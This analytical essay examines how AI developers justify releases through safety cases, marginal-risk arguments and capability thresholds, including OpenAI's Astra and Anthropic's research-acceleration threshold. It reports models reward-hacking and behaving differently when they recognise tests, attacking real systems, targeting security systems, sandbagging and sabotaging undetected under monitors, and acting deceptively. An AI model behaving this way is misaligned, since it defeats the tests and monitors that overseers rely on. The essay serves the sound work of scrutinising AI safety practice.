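OpenAI's justification draws on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group. It also draws on outside experts "as available and appropriate", so the company does not have to consult them. In its first framework, OpenAI promised independent audits of its test results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the company ignored that promise, and argues that neither the advisory group nor the board is likely to stop something the company's leaders want. That argument is a prediction rather than a finding, but nothing in the framework rules it out, because the chief executive makes the decision.

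Google's unnamed governance body reviews the safety case before release and again after any material change. Outsiders cannot judge how independent the body is without knowing who sits on it.

All three companies therefore mainly have to convince themselves. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outside "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws in the argument. Outsiders have already proved useful for testing safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the August report shows that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

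### Can readers trust the argument?

A company that writes its own safety case also chooses what goes into it. Anthropic relies partly on its monitors to catch serious misbehaviour. But a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress points out that an April 2026 incident in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began the review that uncovered the incident two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the August report might have included the argument about monitoring but not the incident that weakens it.

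The best reply is that Anthropic did publish a great deal of evidence against itself, including the missing classifiers and several mistakes in training. Mowshowitz was left more worried about the risk but more impressed by the company's candour. But readers can weigh only the failures that a company has found and decided to disclose. Outside reviewers with access to internal records could reveal the failures it chose not to disclose and some of those it missed.

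Another worry is that a skilled writer can argue convincingly for almost anything, whereas a test can give results that the company running it doesn't want. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people think less clearly, and that developers would do better to collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who report the criticism, reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt is right about much of the work on AI but not about the method.

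Tests don't avoid the problem, since someone still has to argue that the results bear on the real danger. Publishing an argument can also backfire. Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic had presented its best reasons, found them weaker than expected, and became somewhat less confident that the risk was low. A bare statement that the safeguards were "appropriate" would have given critics no reasoning to assess.

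The hardest objection is that a model may recognise or distort its own evaluation. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward in its tasks by whatever means worked. When the researchers presented an impossible coding task as a test for cheating, the model cheated much less, often reasoning that this was the behaviour expected in the test. A safety case based on that test would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

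Recognition can also distort the evidence in the other direction. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that there was clear evidence the internet was real, and that the model still took offensive actions when researchers edited the record to make that clearer. A model's statements about its situation may therefore be a poor guide to why it acts.

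Developers rely heavily on that written reasoning, but Anthropic weakened its own evidence by mistakenly letting the reasoning affect the rewards in some of its training, including about 5% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic believes the mistake made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

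Tests can miss rare behaviour even when a model isn't pretending. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time, but it would happen about ten times in a million tasks in real use. A model that deliberately waited until it was outside a test would be even harder to catch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI on these grounds for being willing to accept good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model is aligned.

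A developer can depend less on a model's honesty by running it under controls that would hold even if it were hostile, and by looking for evidence inside the network as well as in its behaviour. Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, including a careful look at whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. Dependence on models' honesty is already a problem on a small scale. Anthropic admits that its internal monitoring has simple weaknesses, and it offers as reassurance that its models did not mention them when asked to guess, which is reassuring only if the models were trying to identify them.

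### When a convincing case is false

If a jailbreak that nobody thought of gets reliable answers from the biology model, the model is dangerous even if its safety case convinces every reviewer. A conclusion can also be correct when the evidence offered for it is inadequate. METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research, although later evidence did.

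So a good argument may make it reasonable to release a system, because executives and regulators can act only on the evidence they have, but it does not make the system safe. A developer that made an honest and thorough case deserves less blame after a disaster than one that made none. But the first developer should then claim only that it had good reason to think the system was safe.

A convincing but false safety case can add to the danger, because a company that trusts it may monitor a model less closely or give it to more people. In the same way, the *Titanic* carried too few lifeboats because people trusted its hull.

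How soon anyone discovers the mistake depends partly on how specific the case is. If a developer writes that its classifiers screen all traffic, including contractors' traffic, it can check this every week. If it writes only that its safeguards are adequate, nobody knows what to check, and a gap like the one at Anthropic can last for eleven months.

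## Can rivals' models or expected benefits make a risk acceptable?

A developer that cannot show that its model's risk is low may still argue for releasing the model. It can argue that attackers already have other models to use. The developer is then judging its model by marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available models and tools already pose, instead of absolute risk, the whole risk it poses. The developer can also argue that the model will do more good than harm, which is a reason to accept the risk without measuring it differently.

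### Clauses about rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". Apart from an exception in a footnote, the commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic gave up most of it when it rewrote the policy that month. It still commits unconditionally to some safeguards, including its present protections against models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but it now presents the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

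For models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own efforts are at least as good as theirs.

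Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor has an equally advanced model, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence, so doubt favours going ahead, whereas under Anthropic's earlier rule for capability thresholds it favoured caution. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

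Anthropic also restricts its own use of arguments from marginal risk. In every Risk Report, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and admit when that risk is significant. If it judges that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits, and describe what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These conditions are useful, but Anthropic decides whether the risk across the industry is high and whether the comparison's role is "major".

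Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical threshold in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it.

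OpenAI added the condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards after a rival does. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 20%, the condition would let OpenAI go down to 21%, and lower still if the rival weakened its safeguards again. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent such a drop.

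Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it also takes into account the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. It doesn't have to announce this publicly. The rules on accepting risk in OpenAI's governance framework, however, don't mention rivals' models. OpenAI may also change the Preparedness Framework's clause in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

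Google DeepMind routinely compares its models with rivals' when judging the risk of misuse. It reasons that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker protection of a model's weights than it recommends, if others protect similar models to the same level. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it attaches no special conditions to these comparisons.

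In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta made the comparison part of its thresholds by defining them by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two companies' models could each guide a novice through making a weapon, then on a strict reading neither uniquely enabled it. In the current version, Meta mostly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute", which both could. Meta keeps "uniquely enable" only in part of its definition of the critical threshold, for releases whose risk it cannot mitigate.

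### Ten small shares

Suppose ten developers each run an AI system with an independent 0.5% chance a year of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

and over ten years it is about 39%. If one developer stopped, the yearly figure would fall only to 4.4%. Each of the ten can therefore truthfully call its share small. If that were enough to make a share acceptable, all ten could go ahead, and the world would face a chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 20 every year.

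The argument fails even when only one company uses it. The tenth developer's system would create a risk of 0.5% on its own, and it adds 0.48 percentage points alongside nine others. Its marginal risk is almost the same as its absolute risk, and only looks smaller next to the risk its competitors create. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the tenth developer adds about 48,000 expected deaths a year.

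Dangers that begin inside an AI company mostly work this way, because a misaligned model at one developer does nothing to prevent a misaligned model at another. Consistent with this, Google DeepMind lists other companies' models as a factor in judging whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, but not in judging its safeguards against a model that might undermine human control. Anthropic's conditions for marginal-risk arguments do not make this distinction.

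### One unguarded model

Misuse can work differently. Suppose anyone can already download a model that has no safeguards and guides novices through making a pathogen. If a second developer puts strict filters on an equally capable model, the filters will inconvenience honest biologists and hardly slow down an attacker. The invented figures below illustrate the yearly chance of an attack.

| | First model guarded | First model unguarded |
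|---|---|---|
| Second model guarded | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Second model unguarded | 3.0% | 3.1% |

Safeguards on the second model cut the risk by 2.9 percentage points if the first model has them too, but by only 0.1 points if it doesn't. This is why Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The marginal argument is strong when the first model lacks safeguards, because the second developer then has little reason to keep its filters if they are expensive and prevent almost nothing.

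But the second model has to be a true substitute for the first. If it is better at the step attackers find hard, it may add a great deal of risk. It may also add risk by being easier to use, since a would-be poisoner who could never install a downloaded model could still use a free chatbot. An attacker with both models could use each to check the other's answers for mistakes. The first model also has to stay available. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, but a company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Attackers would then use the unguarded second model instead.

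Under this argument, when both models are unguarded, each developer can also truthfully say that its own adds only 0.1 percentage points, although together they are responsible for nearly all of the 3.1%. Neither can do much about this alone, but they could agree to add safeguards, or a government could require both to do so. Anthropic defines marginal-risk analysis in terms of the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, but those risks are unavoidable only for one company acting alone. A developer that relies on the argument therefore has a strong reason to work for common rules.

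### The choice of baseline

Uplift depends on which tools a developer compares its model with. Suppose a team of novices with money and a year to spend would have a 10% chance of making a known pathogen with a new model's help. All the figures here are invented.

| What the team would use instead | Chance without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 1% | 10 times |
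| Tools of 2023 | 2% | 5 times |
| The best other models today | 8% | 1.25 times |

The model is the same in every row, but a company could call the model's help enormous or marginal depending on the comparison it chose. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 in both of its frameworks. The baseline in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the online resources of 2023, and the policy assumed attackers with funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise. For novel weapons, Anthropic's current policy gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind and Meta don't choose a year. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Meta considers whether the same harm is possible with existing tools but without general-purpose AI.

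A baseline that moves with the technology can hide a large change. If each new model makes the novices 25% more likely to succeed than the last one did, a 1% chance of success grows to about 9.3% after ten releases (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), yet no developer reports an uplift of more than 25%. A fixed baseline shows the whole increase. Anthropic said it used a 2023 baseline because it wanted to understand how much risk the current generations of models were creating.

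A fixed baseline measures how much AI has changed the danger since a chosen year, but a company deciding on a release also needs to know what that release will change. The comparison also gets harder to test over time. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that the comparison was hard to make in practice, and a tester who wants to recreate 2021 now has to keep volunteers away from search engines that give AI-written answers. Eventually almost every new model will be so far above a 2021 baseline that it will no longer help distinguish between them.

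Google DeepMind and OpenAI compare a model with older tools to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, then consider rivals' current models when they judge the remaining risk. This order is sensible because a model that adds little to today's danger still gets a full assessment. But the final judgment may depend on rivals' models, so readers also need to know the total risk. California's law leaves less room for this problem because its exception for publicly available information does not count what other AI models provide. A developer cannot put a risk outside the law's definition by showing that a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

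### Worth the risk, but not safe

Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so, why. Google DeepMind requires safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". For cyberattack, it thinks stricter security for model weights would probably hold back innovation too much, partly because defenders can use AI as well. For a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, it recommends exceptional security despite the effect on innovation. Google DeepMind's approach resembles the British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but lacks that rule's numerical ceiling.

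Google DeepMind also has an exception for publishing a model's weights. It can find the remaining risk "acceptable" without the recommended level of security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Those benefits are a reason to accept the danger, but they don't reduce it, because people can still remove the model's safeguards. Calling the danger itself acceptable makes it sound smaller than it is.

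Suppose a model would save 50,000 lives a year through better medicine but add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The pandemic risk amounts to an expected 10,000 deaths a year, fewer than the model would save, so a government might reasonably allow the release. The release may be worth the risk without being safe, like the operation that kills one patient in five. A company could publish its estimate of the risk and explain separately why it thinks the benefits justify it.

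A company that counts only the risk its model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose should count benefits the same way. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, it probably gives doctors much of the same help too, so the new model may save far fewer than 50,000 additional lives. Comparing the full benefit with a small part of the risk would make almost any release look worthwhile.

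When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the benefits it considers include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Some of that research needs very capable models. But nearly any successful product helps a company stay at the frontier, so this benefit could justify almost any release. Anthropic could make the argument more convincing by naming the research and explaining why it can't do that work with an unreleased model.

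The 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and several colleagues, argues that people accept options, not risks. A person may accept a risk because it comes with the best available option, and rightly reject the same risk when a better option appears. This supports considering benefits and rivals, but it also requires a developer to consider more than two options. Suppose a release to vetted doctors and biologists would save 45,000 lives a year and add only 1,000 expected deaths. The net gain would be 44,000 lives, compared with 40,000 for the public release. A company that compared the public release only with no release would miss the better choice.

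### Consent and fairness

Totals like these don't show who gains and who loses. Most of the people the model saves might live in countries with good hospitals, while most victims of the pandemic might live elsewhere. Many of the victims would never have used the model, and nobody would have asked them whether they accepted the risk.

Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic comes fairly close to meeting this criterion, because drivers endanger one another but nearly everybody depends on roads for food, work and ambulances. AI development is much further from meeting it. A farmer who never uses AI may face the same pandemic risk as the executives who release a model, but has no say in the decision and owns no shares in the company.

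Requiring everybody's consent would go too far, because one objector could then stop every bus and power station. Hansson's criterion avoids this by judging the whole system of risks and benefits rather than each exposure separately. A developer could reply that the farmer will benefit from new medicines, and that may well be true. But the developer would need some reason to think the medicines will reach the farmer, and it could help make that happen, for example by paying for vaccines in poor countries. Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's test of benefits requires staff to consider who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

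People also live with risks they have not accepted. In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues published a survey in which 76 people judged 30 activities and technologies, such as smoking and nuclear power. They generally thought the existing risks were too high, although they would accept more risk from things that brought greater benefits. Similarly, unguarded models on the internet show what attackers can already do, but not that the public has accepted the risk.

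### The case for not stopping alone

Anthropic defends its rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. It argues that if careful developers paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

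The argument could be right, but it depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer's models create a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and those of three careless rivals create 2% each, all independent. The total is

1 − 0.995 × 0.98³ ≈ 6.4%

If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5.9%. If the loss of its research and example raises each rival's risk to 2.3%, the total is 6.7%, and stopping has made the world more dangerous. The break-even point is a risk of about 2.16% per rival, so the careful developer's influence would not have to be very large. But a company at the frontier may also make its rivals hurry. If they would slow down without it, and each rival's risk fell to 1.7%, the total would be 5.0%. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of either effect.

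Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences other companies. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies now use similar classifiers against biological weapons. But this influence can also spread a weaker policy. GovAI's commentary on the rewrite warns that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

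Anthropic also argued that it could not meet some of the old requirements alone. It quoted RAND, an American research organisation, which reported that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. The difficulty of reaching that level of security is a good reason not to promise it, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, since a company that cannot protect a model can still decide not to train it.

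### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's promise to keep risk acceptable always had an exception, which later versions of its policy broadened. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it used the exception, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

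Before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now starts with weaker commitments and promises stronger ones only if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. GovAI reports that many people had thought the pause commitment was binding, that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some have lost trust in its commitments as a result. The organisers of a November 2026 statement against the company also cited the change.

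Anthropic did not violate the terms of the old policy, which allowed the board to approve changes. People who relied on Anthropic's description of the policy have a stronger complaint. The 2025 policy opens by stating the commitment without any exception, and the footnote about competitors comes thirteen pages later. Such a promise is useful mainly because it binds a company when keeping it becomes difficult. If the company can withdraw it as that moment approaches, employees and governments should give less weight to its next promise.

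Researchers at GovAI first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If the promise to pause had stayed in place and Anthropic had used the exception, the company would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better to be honest about a commitment than to leave one in place that nobody will follow, and they value the new Risk Reports. But they also expect that a pause would cause much more alarm than a report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk while defending a release.

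Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and required approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust for each exception. It now requires that approval when marginal risk plays a major role, but pausing is no longer the default. GovAI suggests a similar step, board approval for every release above a certain level of capability, which would add little burden and would not depend on competitors.

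GovAI also argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports "collective action among frontier labs", along with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. If such rules applied to every developer that could release an unguarded model, companies would have much less reason to defend their own risks by citing their rivals'.

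## What happened when models crossed the thresholds?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI reached a cyberattack threshold that none of its models had reached before, and Anthropic did the same with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Each company had to work out what the wording of its own framework required while valuable models were at stake.

### Astra reaches Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the lower threshold, High.

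On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met the Critical threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required this slowdown. "Safe" here meant margin under uncertainty, because OpenAI accepted delays over a danger it had not confirmed.

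On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) connected the pause with the framework's commitment to stop development at Critical, and reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its work over safety. But on September 1 OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident, to strengthen the systems in which it trains models. By that account, the training stopped more because of an accident than because of the threshold. "Safe" here meant something close to absence of harm, since the incident led to a pause even though its harm was far too small to count as severe.

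OpenAI's duty to halt development of a Critical model is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it ends once the company has specified good enough safeguards, even if it hasn't implemented them yet. On August 7, OpenAI announced the pause and the new controls in the same post, and work that already met the controls could continue. It restarted the largest run on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra had met the threshold.

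Some of the new controls were strict, though. When the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to single events and adds a deadline, which the rule for whole models lacks.

### The case for releasing it

By September 1 OpenAI had stronger evidence about what Astra could do. The model got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two new flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

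In the same post, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework". It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. This judgment repeats the framework's own phrase, and OpenAI did not include an estimate of the remaining risk with it. Much of the evidence it offered compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
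|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Went after the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task | 56% | 0% |
| Serious flags for misaligned behaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

These results place Astra above Sol on Hansson's comparative scale of safety, but they don't show where on that scale a Critical model becomes safe enough. The comparison is also less favourable than it looks, because Astra can do more damage than Sol. In the jailbreak tests, Sol failed to refuse 41% of the time and Astra 8.5%. If each such failure by Astra were ten times as harmful as one by Sol, the expected harm per attempt would be

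Sol: 0.41 × 1 = 0.41

Astra: 0.085 × 10 = 0.85

so the model that refuses more would be about twice as dangerous. The factor of ten is invented, but OpenAI would need some such factor to get from refusal rates to risk.

The refusal figures do not cover all of OpenAI's safeguards. Separate classifiers screen for misuse, and the model refuses more kinds of request from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Limiting access is probably the most convincing of these measures, since it protects against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

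The zero in the second row also needs some caution. OpenAI modelled that test on the Hugging Face incident, and seeing no failures in 100 such tests would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. On September 9 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it had published with the model. The revision clarified how the test related to Astra's training and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The correction was fair, but it came six days after the release.

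OpenAI had set no probability bound, although "sufficiently minimize" sounds like bounded probability. It therefore relied on assurance by argument to justify the release, and much of the argument was that Astra behaved better than its predecessor.

### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

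OpenAI's main reply is that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to hide. In its other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text.

The reply is reasonable, but the problem may affect the evidence it relies on. OpenAI treats alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour by the model itself, and monitoring as a second layer. If monitors flag Astra half as often as Sol, Astra may be misbehaving half as often, or it may be showing less of what it does. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 80 cases, while Astra misbehaves 80 times and they catch 40. Flags would fall by half, but misbehaviour by only a fifth. Tests that look at what the model did rather than what it wrote avoid this weakness. The test in which Astra never targeted the security systems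 may therefore be better evidence of alignment than the flags.

OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, which took significant computing power. It also called for ways to check alignment that do not depend on written reasoning. It did not postpone the release. An engineer who found one of two barriers weakened might have waited until the other was demonstrably stronger, but OpenAI judged that it already was.

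### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but dropped the plan, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

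No capability threshold explains this decision, because the Preparedness Framework has none for deception. The decision seems to have depended on whether the rate of misbehaviour in tests stayed within a limit that OpenAI set internally. It was stricter than anything the framework clearly required, and it probably cost OpenAI a good deal.

OpenAI cleared Astra under a framework it had already decided to rewrite. It wanted the new approach to cover training as well as release, and Constantin reported that the company thought the existing framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The finding that Astra met the framework's standard is less reassuring when the company that wrote it has just called for a broader one, although rewriting the rules while Astra was awaiting release would have looked worse.

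### Anthropic rewords its research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed several times. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this threshold into two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, and the higher level if it would dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then adjusted this threshold in April and July.

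Under the July wording, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect and double the fastest rate it has sustained without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

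The July change excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown in research. Suppose AI capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year, but would now rise by only 5 without AI's help because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI brings the rate back up to 10, it has doubled the pace of research, but capabilities are improving no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because it wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. A steady rate of improvement gives less reason to expect this.

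The change came five weeks before a Risk Report in which Anthropic had to say whether it had crossed the threshold. The timing was convenient for the company, but the change doesn't seem to have determined the answer. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the August report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company therefore probably wouldn't have crossed the threshold under the older test either.

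SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had become less confident that it had not reached the threshold. By then, Claude was writing most of the code added to the company's products. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased system that Anthropic called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, but Axios noted that the company was not slowing development broadly. So in August Anthropic relied on its best estimate of the acceleration, with no visible margin in case that estimate was too low.

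### METR's reviews

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this point in May. It objected that the February Risk Report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and said that such surveys tend to produce poorly calibrated answers. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

METR made its own assessment from August to October, spending 11 weeks on data about Anthropic's models, computing power and workforce, and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so,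 AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's published estimates had been at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. The threshold of 2 lies inside METR's range, so whether it counts as crossed depends on how a company handles uncertainty. Anthropic's 2024 rule would have counted it as crossed, but under the current policy the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is.

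Doubling the pace of progress also takes a much larger change in research than the word suggests. In the policy's example, where computing power and better methods each contribute a factor of three in a normal year, it means 81-fold growth in effective compute instead of ninefold. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the rest:

81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3³

Methods must therefore improve three times as fast as usual. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar estimate but also accounts for the computing power researchers need for experiments. If the speed of research depends equally on labour and computing power, it grows with the square root of each, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses that AI now multiplies researchers'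 work by about ten, after allowing for the easiest discoveries running out. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. These rough figures suggest that a threshold set at double the overall pace provides a rather late warning.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". If METR is right, the models were still safe in the sense of bounded probability, but the early warning failed, because Anthropic used up part of its safety margin without noticing.

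Outsiders cannot check much of this and must rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their research. That is a good reason in this case, since faster research elsewhere is part of the danger. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, which is more than most outside auditors of AI companies have been able to do so far.

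### Met on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. In early November it added text on AI safety to its investor filing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Cotra quotes the filing's statement that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

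On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this, and the purpose of a margin is to let a developer act on a forecast. But the policy had contained the words "observe or expect" since at least July. If Anthropic expected a doubling in November, readers can fairly ask what it expected in August, when it was already reporting early signs of acceleration. New evidence may have changed its forecast, or METR's review may have made its earlier conclusion hard to defend.

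Anthropic and METR also disagree about whether progress has already doubled. METR estimates that it had over the past year, while Anthropic said only that it expected this. The difference matters little under the policy, because expecting to meet a threshold counts the same as having been observed to meet it.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold triggers outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and puts into effect the two promises to delay that depend on competitors. Unlike crossing OpenAI's Critical threshold, it does not oblige the company to halt. It mainly changes what Anthropic has to argue and who can examine the argument, so "safe" here means assurance.

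### The statement and the delay

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build such AI first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

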